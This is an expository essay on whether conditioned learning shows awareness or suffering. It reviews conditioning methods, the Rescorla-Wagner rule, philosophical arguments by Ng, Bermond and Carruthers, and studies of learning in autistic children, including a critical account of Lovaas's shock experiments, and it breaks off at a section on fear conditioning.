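# Conditioned learning without reflective awareness: evidence from autism, decorticate animals and isolated brain-stem tissue

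## Conditioning, awareness and the parts of the brain involved

Conditioning is learning from the way events follow one another. An animal comes to react to a signal because something important regularly follows it, or it performs an action more or less often because of the action's results. Psychologists have studied both kinds of learning for more than a century, in people and many kinds of animals, mostly using events that people find pleasant or unpleasant, such as food, electric shocks and puffs of air to the eye. Many people therefore take an animal's learning from a shock as a sign that the shock hurt, though philosophers and scientists dispute what conditioning can show about suffering. Much of the dispute concerns learning in people and animals whose awareness seems reduced, and in nervous systems with large parts missing.

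### Classical and operant conditioning

Around 1900 the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov rang a bell and then fed a dog. After enough repetitions, the dog salivated at the bell. This is classical conditioning, in which one event comes to signal another and to trigger a response that at first only the other event triggered. Noba's textbook module *Conditioning and Learning* explains that the food is the unconditioned stimulus, because it makes a dog salivate without training. The bell is the conditioned stimulus, and salivating at the bell is the conditioned response.

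Much of the research on the brain's role in conditioning uses eyeblink conditioning. A tone comes just before a puff of air to the eye, and after training the eyelid closes at the tone. Winton, Pious and Rasmussen (2025), in *Training on multiple days results in better learning in embedded eyeblink conditioning*, gave 45 young adults 100 such trials on each of three days while they read, wrote essays or watched a programme. Conditioned blinks appeared on the first day. The share of trials with a conditioned blink rose by about 14 percentage points on the second day and 5 more on the third. Rabbits learn more slowly and typically need 10 to 15 days.

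In operant conditioning, an animal learns from the consequences of its own behaviour. When a hungry rat happens to press a lever and a food pellet drops, the rat starts pressing the lever more often. A consequence that makes an action more frequent is a reinforcer, and one that makes it less frequent is a punisher. Either is called positive if it adds something and negative if it takes something away. If pressing the lever switches off a loud noise and the rat presses more, that is negative reinforcement, which people often confuse with punishment. Edward Thorndike, who first studied this kind of learning, referred to feeling in his law of effect, which held that animals repeat actions with satisfying results. The modern definitions mention only how often the animal acts.

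Two rats may press a lever equally often, one because it currently wants the food (a goal-directed action) and the other because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the press (a habit). A test called outcome devaluation can tell the two apart. In the version Noba describes, a rat learns to press one lever for sugar solution and another for pellets. The experimenter then pairs the sugar with illness, away from the levers, and finally lets the rat press the levers without rewards. A rat with moderate training avoids the sugar lever, so it must have remembered what that lever produced and combined the memory with the sugar's new value. After months of practice, a rat still presses the sugar lever.

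Timing also matters in classical conditioning. In delay conditioning, the signal lasts until the predicted event arrives. In trace conditioning, the signal stops and the event comes after an empty gap, so something in the nervous system has to connect the signal to the event across the gap. The gap can be very short. In the mouse experiment of *Training-Dependent Associative Learning Induced Neocortical Structural Plasticity*, a device moved the whiskers for 250 milliseconds, and a mild shock near the eye followed after a gap of another 250 milliseconds.

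### Separating learning from arousal

An animal that has just received several shocks is jumpy and may blink at any tone. Such a blink looks like a conditioned response even though the animal has learned nothing about the tone. Experimenters usually control for this with a second group that receives the same signals and shocks, but never close together. In the trace experiment, 15 mice received whisker movement and shock in sequence, and 15 others received the two separately. Arousal should affect both groups alike, so extra blinking in the first group is evidence of learning.

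Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, found a flaw in using an unpaired group as the control. If shocks never follow soon after a tone, the tone signals safety, and the animals may learn this. The experiment then compares two kinds of learning. Rescorla proposed a "truly random" control, in which tones and shocks occur independently and sometimes coincide by chance. Rescorla's later experiment, *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*, showed that conditioning depends on whether the signal changes the probability of the event. The tone produced no fear when shocks were equally likely without it, even though the two had often occurred together, but it produced a good deal of fear when the same shocks came only during the tone.

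The random control has not replaced the older unpaired control. Teaching material from Tufts University cites evidence that random schedules can themselves produce some learning, and favors unpaired presentations. The flaw that Rescorla identified is only a limited problem when the question is whether a damaged or isolated nervous system can learn at all. The two groups differ only in the relative timing of events, so a reliable difference in their responses means that the nervous system registered that timing, whichever group did the learning.

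Some experiments lack an unpaired group. *Young Domestic Pigs (Sus scrofa) Can Perform Pavlovian Eyeblink Conditioning* describes one of them. The researchers acknowledge that in theory the pigs might merely have become sensitive to the tone, but they think this unlikely because the pigs' eyelids were most fully closed just as the puff arrived. General jumpiness would not obviously produce such timing, so the timing is useful evidence of conditioning, though weaker than a control group would provide.

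Operant conditioning needs a different control, one that tests whether the animal's own action made the difference. The standard control is a yoked partner. One animal, the master, receives a shock or a reward whenever it acts in a certain way, and its partner receives the same shock or reward at the same moment, whatever the partner is doing. If only the master changes its behaviour, the shocks or rewards alone cannot explain the change.

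Yoking two different animals can be misleading, however. Suppose food makes some rats restless and leaves others placid, and no rat learns anything. A restless master bumps the lever often, earns more food and becomes more restless, while its placid partner gets the same food and stays placid. When the master is the placid one, it earns little food, so its excitable partner gets too little to become restless. Over many pairs, the masters press more than their partners and seem to have learned.

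Gregory, Diefenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Brain Architecture of Punishment Learning*, compared each mouse with itself to remove differences between animals. Eight mice worked for food on two levers, which alternated every five minutes. On the first lever, every eighth press also brought a brief foot shock. While the mouse had the second lever, the apparatus replayed those shocks at the same times, regardless of its presses. The mice pressed the first lever much less, but their preference for the second did not fall. The number and timing of shocks were the same on both levers, so the suppression depended on the link between pressing and shock. A mouse's sensitivity to shock could still change from one block to the next, but this is less of a concern than a permanent difference between two animals.

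### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put classical conditioning into one line of arithmetic, which Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, call the most influential theory of associative learning. After each trial the strength of the association changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − V)

Here V is the associative strength of the signal, roughly how strongly it calls up the event it predicts. Its maximum, λ, depends on the size of the unconditioned stimulus, so a stronger shock supports more learning. The terms α and β, both between 0 and 1, set the speed of learning. α depends on how noticeable the signal is, and β depends on the unconditioned stimulus. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the signal already predicted.

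Take αβ = 0.2 and λ = 1, and start from no association:

| Trial | V before | Prediction error (λ − V) | Change in V | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.128 | 0.488 |

Each trial closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so learning is fast at first and then levels off. After ten trials, V is about 0.89. If the event stops occurring, λ drops to zero, the error becomes negative and V declines, just as a conditioned response fades when food no longer follows the bell.

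When several signals occur together, V in the brackets stands for the sum of their strengths, which accounts for much of the rule's success. Suppose a tone already predicts a shock fully and the experimenter adds a light. The error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the light gains no strength, however often the shock follows it. Leon Kamin had found this effect, called blocking, in rats. More surprisingly, the rule predicts that two signals trained separately to full strength will weaken when they are presented together with the same reward. Together they predict 2 but the animal receives 1, so the error is −1 and both fall to 0.8, even though the reward comes every time. Gershman Lab's *Learning to predict*, a textbook chapter, reports that animals do respond less after such training.

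The rule has known failures. Animals are slower to learn about a signal that they have often met with nothing following it. The rule predicts no such delay, because nothing was expected and nothing came. It also leaves out the time between trials. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave thirsty mice a tone followed by sugar water, either about every minute or about every ten minutes. The mice trained every ten minutes needed 8.8 trials on average to learn, and those trained every minute needed 94, so both groups learned after about the same total time. With αβ fixed, the rule predicts the same number of trials for both.

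The rule describes a good deal of learning without any term for pleasure or pain. This does not show that a brain that learns in accordance with the rule feels nothing, just as the lack of a term for colour in the equation for a falling stone does not show that the stone is colourless. A living animal might or might not feel the process that fixes λ, the impact of the shock, and the arithmetic would be the same either way. Whether the brains that do the learning also feel therefore depends on facts about those brains that the rule leaves out.

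### Reflective awareness, sentience and contingency awareness

The word "awareness" covers several capacities, and evidence about one is easy to mistake for evidence about another. Reflective awareness is knowing that you are in a certain mental state and being able to think about it, as when someone notices a headache and wonders how long it will last. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of the headache. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, point out that some writers use "sentience" more broadly, for any subjective experience, but debates about animal welfare usually concern the narrower sense. A person who can report that the tone predicts the puff, or that pressing the lever brings the food, has contingency awareness.

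A person can have sentience and reflective awareness without contingency awareness. People can come to prefer a flavour that has accompanied sugar or fat without being aware of the pairing, according to Noba. For example, someone who has drunk a certain tea only with sugar in it may now like its taste even unsweetened. The drinker can enjoy the tea and reflect on the enjoyment without knowing that the sugar is responsible. A newborn baby who cries when a nurse pricks its heel is probably sentient but not reflectively aware, since most people believe that the prick hurts and few believe that the baby thinks about its pain.

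A person who cannot say what predicted a shock may still have felt the shock. Animals cannot make verbal reports, so the lack of a report is not evidence for or against feeling. Signs of emotion do not easily settle whether an animal feels anything either. Browning and Birch describe the biologist Marian Dawkins's objection that researchers find evidence of an emotional state in an animal and assume that the animal consciously feels it, although studies of people suggest that some emotional states are unconscious.

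### From spinal cord to cortex

The nervous system has the same basic plan in all vertebrates. The spinal cord runs up into the brain stem, which consists, from bottom to top, of the medulla, the pons and the midbrain. The cerebellum sits behind the pons. The forebrain lies above the midbrain, with the thalamus and hypothalamus at its core, the basal ganglia around them and, in mammals, the cerebral cortex on the outside. The largest part of the cortex is the neocortex, a layered sheet. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, belongs to an older part.

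Researchers have removed or disconnected the upper levels of the brain in two main ways. Decortication removes the cerebral cortex, or in many studies only the neocortex, and leaves the deeper forebrain in place. Decerebration cuts through the brain stem, usually at the midbrain, which disconnects the whole forebrain from the body even if it stays in the skull.

| Structure | Some of its work | After decortication | After decerebration |
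|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | Withdrawal reflexes, stepping | Remains | Remains |
| Medulla and pons | Breathing, heartbeat, blinking, chewing | Remain | Remain |
| Cerebellum | Timing and adjusting movements | Remains | Remains |
| Midbrain | Turning towards sights and sounds, defensive reactions | Remains | Remains in part, depending on the cut |
| Thalamus and hypothalamus | Passing sensory signals to the cortex; hunger, thirst, body temperature | Remain, though much of the thalamus degenerates | Disconnected |
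| Basal ganglia | Selecting actions, learning from reward | Remain | Disconnected |
| Neocortex | Detailed perception, planning, language in people | Gone | Disconnected |

A decorticate animal therefore keeps far more of its brain than a decerebrate one, including the basal ganglia. These receive dopamine from cells in the midbrain, and on a widely held view dopamine carries the brain's prediction error for reward. An isolated brain-stem preparation keeps much less than either animal. The experimenter removes the brain stem, keeps it alive in fluid and stimulates its nerves electrically. How much each case can show about feeling depends on where in the brain feeling arises, which scientists disagree about. Some hold that pain requires a neocortex, while Browning and Birch report that others have argued the midbrain is enough for experience.

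Winton and colleagues summarise the circuit for the conditioned blink, which is known in some detail. Signals from the tone travel through the pons to the cerebellum. Signals from the air puff reach it through the inferior olive, a cluster of cells in the medulla. The outer layer of the cerebellum is its own cortex, which decortication leaves intact. Large neurons in this layer, called Purkinje cells, normally inhibit the cells beneath them. After training, the Purkinje cells pause when the tone sounds, which allows the cells beneath to trigger the blink. This circuit is sufficient for delay conditioning. Trace conditioning also draws on the hippocampus and other parts of the forebrain to bridge the gap between tone and puff. A decerebrate animal should therefore be able to learn to blink at a tone that lasts until the puff, but should have trouble when the tone ends before the puff. For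 a decorticate animal, the outcome of trace training should depend on how much of the hippocampus and the rest of the forebrain the surgeon spared.

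## The argument that conditioning does not show suffering

A rat that presses a lever less often because the lever shocks it has learned from punishment. Whether it also suffered is a separate question. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued on evolutionary grounds that species with flexible behaviour are conscious, but he denied that learning alone proves it. In *The myth of animal suffering* (1997, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Bob Bermond rejected the usual evidence for animal suffering, including evidence from conditioning.

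### Ng's evolutionary argument

Ng wanted to found a science of animal welfare, by which he meant happiness minus suffering. Such a science must first establish which species have good or bad feelings. Nobody can observe feelings directly, so Ng looked for something observable that accompanies them. He settled on plasticity, the ability to choose different responses to the same situation.

Not all learning is plastic in this sense. In habituation, an animal stops reacting to a harmless stimulus that keeps recurring. Ng counts this as non-plastic because the genes fix how the learning goes. His examples of plastic behaviour are macaques washing potatoes and sheepdogs herding. It is doubtful that a conditioned blink is plastic by this standard, since the animal can learn to respond to many signals, but the response is always a blink. A rat that stops working for sugar once sugar has made it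 ill seems a better candidate.

Slightly simplified, Ng's axioms are these:

1. A major biological mechanism that does not help its owner to survive and reproduce disappears in the long run, because it costs energy.
2. Consciousness can help only by changing what the animal does.
3. Consciousness changes what the animal does by influencing its choices, through a system of reward and punishment.
4. Consciousness is a major evolved function of the nervous system.
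5. Plastic species are conscious.

The first four axioms imply that conscious species are plastic, meaning that not all their responses are fixed. Consciousness evolved, so it must be useful (axioms 4 and 1). It can be useful only by changing behaviour, which it does by influencing choices (axioms 2 and 3). An animal whose every response is fixed makes no choices, so consciousness would waste its energy. When a person burns a hand, a reflex pulls the hand back before the pain comes. Ng thinks the pain is useful because it motivates the person to avoid fire in future.

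This result allows a biologist to rule out consciousness in a species with wholly fixed behaviour. Inferring consciousness from flexible behaviour requires the converse, which is axiom 5. Ng accepts axiom 5 because he finds it difficult to imagine an unconscious organism making flexible choices. He also explains why evolution might have produced conscious animals. Genes cannot store the best response to every situation in a complicated environment, so it is more efficient for an animal to have a mind that decides on the spot, with pleasure and pain to steer it towards survival. Oystercatchers, for instance, have to learn how to open mussels. Many slow learners die, but a bird that has the skill can also use it on other shellfish. The example shows why flexible learning can be advantageous despite these deaths, but not why an animal must feel the process that steers the learning.

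A conscious animal might see colours without liking or disliking anything, so showing that it can suffer requires a further step. Ng strengthens axiom 3 by assuming that consciousness influences choices only through reward and punishment. Every conscious species would then be capable of pleasure and pain. Ng admits that the stronger axiom is much more debatable. Monkeys have worked to obtain electric shocks, for example, though he suggests that they may have found the excitement rewarding.

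Ng writes of conditioning, "The ability to learn does not ensure the capability for consciousness." He points out that a computer can learn from its experience of playing chess, and that a frog's spinal cord can learn something even after it is separated from the brain. The chess computer also poses a problem for axiom 5. Such a program can choose moves that no programmer specified in advance, so it is not so hard to imagine an unconscious system that makes flexible choices.

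Ng is just as cautious about treating rigid behaviour as a sign that consciousness is missing, because conscious people can behave rigidly too. A goose that has begun to roll a stray egg back to its nest looks mindless when it finishes the movement even after someone takes the egg away. Ng did something similar as a new driver, when he sometimes saw that his car's choke was already pushed in and pushed it again anyway.

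Axiom 4 is also open to dispute. In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit replies to a critic who doubts that consciousness is an adaptation. If it is a by-product, it could occur in animals that don't benefit from it, and even the first result would fail. Ng (2016), in *Consciousness and evolutionary biology*, restated only that first result, that conscious species are flexible and biologists can therefore rule out consciousness in inflexible ones. This half of the argument is better supported, but it does not let us infer from a rat's learning that the rat feels pain.

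### Bermond's argument

Bermond (2001), in *A Neuropsychological and Evolutionary Approach to Animal Consciousness and Animal Suffering*, lists eight arguments for animal suffering that he considers mistaken. They include arguments from animals' physiological stress responses, their emotional behaviour and their conditioning by negative reinforcers, by which he seems to mean any learning from unpleasant events. He refers readers to his earlier work for his reasons. Marian Dawkins accepted part of Bermond's 1997 essay, agreeing that no existing measure demonstrates conscious suffering in an animal.

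Bermond's 2001 paper includes conditioning in a list of things that people can do without consciousness, along with learning grammars and acquiring complex skills. If people can learn without awareness, an animal's learning cannot prove that the animal is aware.

Bermond also makes the much stronger claim that most animals cannot suffer. He defines consciousness as "knowing that you know", which amounts to reflective awareness, and suffering as a conscious negative mental state. He allows that animals might have what he calls an irreflexive consciousness, which contains sensations but no thoughts about them and no sense of past or future. In his view, an animal with only this kind of consciousness could register pain as a stimulus, as it might register a colour, without finding it unpleasant. It could not experience pain as an emotion, and he holds that only emotional pain involves suffering.

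Bermond's main evidence comes from frontal lobotomy, an operation that damages the prefrontal cortex. Surgeons used it in the 1940s and 1950s to treat chronic pain. Before the operation, the pain was overwhelming and constantly at the centre of the patients' attention. Afterwards, they said the pain itself had not changed but no longer bothered them. Bermond concludes that suffering depends on the prefrontal cortex and the reflection it makes possible. He adds that people can make dental treatment hurt less by thinking about something else.

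After lobotomy, patients also showed emotion more often than before, but each episode was shorter and depended on whatever was in front of them. Bermond sees the same pattern in animals. A lioness will mate with a new male within days of his killing her cubs, and a monkey that carries her dead baby around stops showing signs of grief once the body is gone. He infers that emotional behaviour does not require emotional feeling, and that emotions outlast their causes because they are felt. The inference is weak for pain, because a feeling that ends when its cause ends, such as the pain of a ten-second burn, is still a feeling.

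Bermond also offers even weaker evidence. He repeats a story about a surgeon in the First World War who amputated Cossack soldiers' limbs without anaesthetic and saw no signs of pain. He takes it to show that people who expect less pain suffer less. But he also insists that pain behaviour does not reveal suffering. If so, the soldiers' lack of pain behaviour cannot show that they were not suffering.

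Bermond has two arguments for his conclusion about species. The first is anatomical. He writes that among animals, only the anthropoid apes, such as chimpanzees and orangutans, have a well-developed prefrontal cortex. The second is evolutionary. Like Ng, Bermond assumes that consciousness must be useful to have survived. Ng thinks it is useful because pleasure and pain guide what an animal pursues and avoids, while Bermond thinks emotional feeling makes an animal stop, hold back the obvious reaction and plan a better one. This would help only an animal that can also weigh future consequences, judge others' motives and deceive them. In 2001 he thought that only humans and anthropoid apes had shown these abilities and the self-knowledge that emotional feeling requires, so he concluded that only they could be expected to suffer. The campaign site Animal Freedom reports that in 1997 he had also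 allowed for dolphins.

If Ng is right about the function of feeling, then feeling is as useful to a rat as it is to a chimpanzee. The evolutionary argument therefore depends on the claim that suffering needs reflection, so it cannot support that claim.

### Whether suffering needs reflection

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defended a similar claim in "Brute Experience" (1989). A driver absorbed in holiday plans can steer around a parked van and a moment later have no idea that they did. The driver must in some sense have seen the van, but Carruthers holds that the experience was not conscious. On his account, an experience is conscious only if whoever has it can consciously think about it. He argued that animals do not think about their own experiences, so all their experiences, including pains, are nonconscious like the driver's. He concluded that these pains do not really warrant our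 sympathy.

The example is inconclusive because the driver may have seen the van consciously and forgotten it at once. The driver was also barely attending to the road, whereas an animal with an injured leg may be attending to nothing but the leg. The driver's experience is therefore weak evidence about what pain is like for that animal.

Carruthers claims in "Brute Experience" that animals' pains are not conscious, but he does not deny that animals have pains. In *Utilitarianism and Animal Suffering*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue*, he suggests that a caterpillar wriggling on a pin is probably showing a mere reflex, like the kick that follows a tap on the knee. But he assumes that all mammals and birds are sentient, partly because mammals behave so flexibly and have brains so similar to ours. He later became less sure of the moral conclusion. In *Sympathy and subjectivity* he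 still held that animals lack conscious mental states, but argued that there is a powerful case for thinking sympathy with them appropriate.

The opposing view is that pain is bad mainly because of how it feels, and that a feeling can exist without a thought about it. An article in The Conversation distinguishes two meanings of "conscious". A state may be conscious because it feels like something to be in it, or because its owner has access to it and can typically report it. Scientists disagree about whether a state can be conscious in only one of these senses. If it can, an animal might hurt without knowing it. Everyday experience gives this view some support. When someone hits a thumb with a hammer, the pain seems to arrive before any thought about it, and severe pain makes it hard to think at all.

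Bermond replies that nobody can imagine an emotion without thoughts. Fear, for example, comes with thoughts such as "How can I escape?" But an animal could have that thought about the danger without noticing that it was afraid. His argument works better for anger, which he says requires someone to blame, and it would also work for guilt. But the pain of a burn requires neither blame nor a view of oneself as one individual among others. Bermond concedes that our failure to imagine experiences without thoughts does not prove them impossible.

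Bermond's argument also depends partly on his definitions. If suffering is by definition conscious, and consciousness is by definition knowing that you know, then an animal without reflection cannot suffer, whatever happens in its brain. For evidence beyond the definitions, he turns to lobotomy patients. Yet these patients could say that their pain was still there and that it no longer troubled them, so they had kept their reflective awareness of the pain and lost the suffering. Bermond could correctly answer that they no longer dwelt on the pain, but they may have stopped dwelling on it because it was no longer unpleasant.

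Relying on what the patients said raises another difficulty. Bermond (1997), in *Consciousness or the Art of Foul Play*, argues that people rarely have insight into the sources of their own behaviour and invent explanations that fit what they already believe. A report of present pain is probably more reliable than an explanation of past behaviour, so this does not defeat the lobotomy evidence. But it is odd that so much of the case rests on patients' accounts of their own minds.

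The evidence also does not clearly single out the part of the brain that Bermond's argument requires. *Minding Mammals* (Shriver, 2006) describes patients who similarly said that they still felt pain but were less bothered by it after surgeons destroyed the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain. All mammals have this region. Shriver also describes an experiment in which researchers tied off a spinal nerve in rats, which made one paw oversensitive. The rats then received shocks to that paw on the dark side of a chamber and equally strong shocks to the other paw on the light side. Rats normally prefer the dark, but these moved to the light much more than before. After damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, they spent about as much time in the dark as they had before the nerve operation, although they still pulled the paw away from the shock.

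The rats behaved as if they could feel the shock but no longer minded it. If that reading is correct, minding pain does not require an ape's prefrontal cortex. The result also bears on conditioning, because the damage removed learned avoidance but not the reflex. In other rats, Johansen and Fields found that chemically exciting the same region made the animals avoid a place where nothing painful had happened to them, and that blocking activity in the region prevented them from learning to avoid a place where something painful had happened. At least one kind of learning from pain therefore depends on a region that helps make pain unpleasant in people.

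A sceptic can still say that the region produces a teaching signal that the rats do not feel. Shriver claims only that the experiments make animal suffering reasonable to believe in, not certain. This is a fair assessment, because the evidence against restricting suffering to apes is stronger than the evidence for any particular account of what rats feel.

### Weiskrantz on patients and animals

The neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz started from patients much like those in Bermond's argument but drew a more hopeful conclusion about animals. *Commentary Responses and Conscious Awareness in Humans* (Weiskrantz, 2001) describes people with amnesia who can learn new information but do not experience it as a memory, and people with damage to the visual cortex who respond correctly to things they report not seeing (blindsight). The leg of a person with a severed spinal cord may also pull back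 from a pinprick they cannot feel. Someone who saw only the behaviour in these cases would wrongly suppose that the person was aware. Weiskrantz infers that behaviour of this sort cannot establish awareness in an animal either.

According to Weiskrantz, an observer needs a "commentary", a second response about the first. In one experiment, a patient pressed one of two keys to indicate which way a spot was moving, and one of two others to indicate whether he had been aware of it. A commentary need not be in words, and it does not guarantee awareness, because it can become automatic. Weiskrantz's example is the British habit of remarking on the weather, which people can do with hardly any thought.

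Animals can give commentaries too. Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig removed the primary visual cortex from one half of monkeys' brains, which affects sight on the opposite side. The monkeys learned to touch a dim light on the affected side for a peanut, and did so almost perfectly. The researchers then used the unaffected side to teach them to touch the light if there was one and press a separate panel if there was none. When lights now appeared on the affected side, the monkeys pressed the "no light" panel. They classified lights they could detect as blanks, much as the human patients do.

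Bermond takes the patients as a reason to doubt that animals are aware, whereas Weiskrantz takes the match between patients and monkeys as evidence that a healthy monkey sees consciously. The operation deprived the monkeys of something that resembles what the patients report having lost. *Behavioural and Neural Evidence for Conscious Sensation in Animals* (2022) likewise treats the contrast between conscious and unconscious states as a sign of sensation. Weiskrantz acknowledges that the inference rests on analogy, and that a monkey which treats a light as a blank might still be aware of something. But people also rely on analogy when they judge that other people are conscious.

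Weiskrantz knew of no comparable experiment on pain, but Shriver describes one that comes fairly close. Monkeys had to hold down a button for food while a device heated their skin, and they could escape the heat by letting go. In a separate task, they earned a reward for pressing a button when the temperature fell from a painful to a harmless level. After damage to part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, the monkeys stopped escaping but could still tell the painful heat from the harmless heat. Lobotomy patients seem to show the same separation between detecting a painful stimulus and being driven to escape it. However, the monkeys did not give a separate response to show whether the heat bothered them.

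Weiskrantz suggests that outcome devaluation can also provide a kind of commentary, because the rat's later behaviour shows what it had expected from its earlier presses. On this view, a goal-directed press is better evidence of awareness than a conditioned blink, which comes with no commentary.

### What a counterexample must show

If something learns from punishment but lacks awareness, then learning from punishment does not prove awareness. This argument against inferring awareness from conditioning is valid, and one sound case would be enough to establish its conclusion.

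The argument shows at most that learning does not prove sentience. If every sentient animal learned from shocks and a quarter of non-sentient systems did too, learning would not prove sentience, but observing it would still multiply the odds of sentience by four. Learning would provide no evidence only if it were equally common in sentient and non-sentient systems, and a few counterexamples cannot establish that.

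In each case, learning must have taken place, which comparison with an unpaired group or a yoked partner can help to establish. The kind of learning also matters. A nerve that comes to respond to a signal may show classical conditioning, but it is a poor guide to the learning of a rat that adjusts its lever pressing when the reward changes. Such a case counts against inferring awareness from learning of the same kind, but is weaker evidence about more complex learning.

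Second, the argument requires that the relevant awareness was absent. Even if some autistic children reflect less on their own mental states, which would need evidence, their learning would show only that learning can occur with reduced reflection. It could show that learning occurs without suffering only if suffering requires reflection, and the evidence for that is poor.

Anyone who counts an animal as unaware because it has no cortex is taking a side in the dispute about where feeling arises. The neuroscientist Björn Merker, for example, holds that the upper brain stem can support feeling. It is also a mistake to treat the learning itself as proof of awareness, because then no counterexample would be possible. William James came close to this mistake when he concluded from the flexible reflexes of a frog's isolated spinal cord that the cord had "conscious intelligence".

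It is far more plausible that brain-stem tissue in a dish has no experiences at all. But the first condition is harder to meet, because the tissue can't close an eyelid or press a lever, so the experimenter has to show that a change in its electrical activity is learning.

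## Autistic children and adults

Autism is a developmental condition that clinicians diagnose from differences in social communication, together with repetitive behaviour, a strong need for sameness or unusually intense interests. Autistic people vary widely. Some are professors, while others speak few or no words and need help with most daily tasks. They are relevant to the argument about conditioning because some psychologists and philosophers have claimed that many autistic people have little awareness of their own mental states. If autistic people lacked this awareness and still learned from reward and punishment, such learning would not require reflective awareness.

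It is easy to show that autistic people learn. The hard part is to show that any awareness is missing.

### Early work with reward and punishment

In *The Development of Performances in Autistic Children in an Automatically Controlled Environment* (1961), Charles Ferster and Marian DeMyer described autistic children in a room with vending machines, toys and other devices that ran on coins. The children learned to earn coins by pressing a key, and their rate of pressing came to depend on how the apparatus scheduled the coins, as response rates depend on reward schedules in rats and pigeons.

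Clinicians soon used rewards to teach skills. *Reinforcement Learning in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Schuetze, Rohr and colleagues, 2017) cites early studies in which autistic children learned to imitate, follow instructions and name objects. The psychologist Ivar Lovaas and his colleagues taught two nonspeaking boys to imitate words. They first gave the boys food for any sound, then only for sounds that soon followed an adult's, and finally only for sounds that matched the adult's. These early studies rarely had yoked partners, but excitement about food could hardly explain why a boy's sounds came to match the adult's.

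Lovaas also used punishment. In *Building Social Behavior in Autistic Children by Use of Electric Shock* (1965), Lovaas, Benson Schaeffer and James Simmons reported on five-year-old twins who hardly responded to adults. The boys stood barefoot on a floor that gave painful shocks. They could end a shock, and later avoid it, by going to an adult who called them. Both learned to come, and they kept coming for months without further shocks. The researchers also used shocks to suppress tantrums and repetitive movements.

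In Lovaas's best-known study, published in 1987, 19 young autistic children received about 40 hours of individual training a week for two years or more. The therapists relied mainly on rewards, but they also said "no" loudly and occasionally slapped a child on the thigh. Nine of the 19 later completed an ordinary first year of school and scored in the normal range on IQ tests, compared with one of 40 children in the comparison groups. Lovaas did not assign the children to groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

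Critics object that the shocks and slaps were cruel. Many autistic adults also reject the aim of making a child look less autistic, for example by stopping hand movements that harm nobody and may calm the child. The autistic researcher Michelle Dawson argued in *The Misbehaviour of Behaviourists* (2004) that behaviour analysts had not held their work with autistic people to ordinary ethical standards. Current programmes emphasise rewards. Schuetze and colleagues report that these programmes produce moderate to large gains on average, though the benefit varies widely between children.

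People who object to the shocks assume that the twins suffered from them. Lovaas and his colleagues also called the shocks painful, and they relied on the boys' wish to escape them. They showed that autistic children can learn from pain, but gave no reason to think that the boys did not feel it.

### Eyeblink conditioning

*Abnormal classical eye-blink conditioning in autism* (Sears et al., 1994) reports the first eyeblink study with autistic people. Eleven autistic participants, aged 7 to 22, and 11 controls of similar ages had 90 trials of delay conditioning. The autistic group learned faster, but their conditioned blinks came early and were unusually large. Reeb-Sutherland and Fox (2014), in a review of eyeblink research on developmental conditions, add that the autistic participants more often blinked twice. They shut the eye soon after the signal, opened it just before the unconditioned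 stimulus arrived and then blinked again, a pattern that gives the eye little protection.

The faster learning may be partly due to how it was measured. *Cerebellar associative sensory learning defects in five mouse autism models* points out that researchers who count only blinks above a fixed size confuse how often people respond with how strongly. Large blinks pass the threshold more easily, so a group with large blinks can seem to learn sooner. Reeb-Sutherland and Fox also warn that the sample was small and its age range wide. The autistic participants had an average IQ of about 106, so the results may not apply to autistic people with an intellectual disability.

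Oristaglio, Hyman West and colleagues (2013), in *Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders Show Abnormal Conditioned Response Timing on Delay*, tested 14 autistic and 16 non-autistic children aged 6 to 15. The children watched a silent film while wearing headphones and goggles with a small air tube. In the first two sessions, they heard a 200-millisecond tone and then, after a 500-millisecond gap, received a puff of air. In the third session, the researchers extended the tone to fill the gap, which changed the task from trace to delay conditioning without changing when the puff came.

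The two groups learned the trace task equally well. At the start of the second session, the autistic children blinked in time on 55% of trials and the other children on 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the tone became longer, the autistic children's blinks suddenly began about 26% earlier than before, while the other children's began 7% earlier. The autistic children then adjusted, and by the last 30 trials the groups were alike again.

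Oristaglio and colleagues had no unpaired group, but the timing of the blinks is evidence of learning, as it was with the pigs. During the first session, the average blink moved from 381 to 469 milliseconds after the start of the tone, closer to the puff at 700 milliseconds.

Welsh and Oristaglio (2016), in *Autism and Classical Eyeblink Conditioning*, divided the same autistic children by diagnosis. Seven had been diagnosed with autistic disorder, and the other seven with either Asperger's disorder or "pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified". American psychiatrists have since merged all three diagnoses into autism spectrum disorder.

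| Group | Children | Average start of blink, trace task | Average start of blink, delay task | Trials with a conditioned blink, delay task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic | 16 | 441 ms | 472 ms | 48% |
| Autistic disorder | 7 | 441 ms | 395 ms | 41% |
| The two other diagnoses | 7 | 468 ms | 443 ms | 46% |

Most of the early blinks in the delay task came from the children with autistic disorder, two of whom fell far outside the range of the non-autistic group. The statistical tests of timing treated every blink as a separate observation, although blinks from one child tend to resemble each other. With only seven children in a group, the timing differences between diagnoses are much less certain than they appear from the tests. The evidence of learning is clearer, since all three groups blinked on similar shares of trials.

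These results are weak evidence about awareness. Even one-month-old babies can learn the delay task. Reeb-Sutherland and Fox also describe an experiment in which children with dyslexia showed no eyeblink conditioning in a single session, and no one infers from this that dyslexic children lack awareness. The trace task is more interesting because it depends more on the forebrain, and the autistic children did as well on it as the others.

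### Learned fear

In fear conditioning, a neutral signal precedes something unpleasant, and researchers measure the body's reaction to the signal. They may record how strongly people startle or how much they sweat, which changes the skin's electrical conductance.

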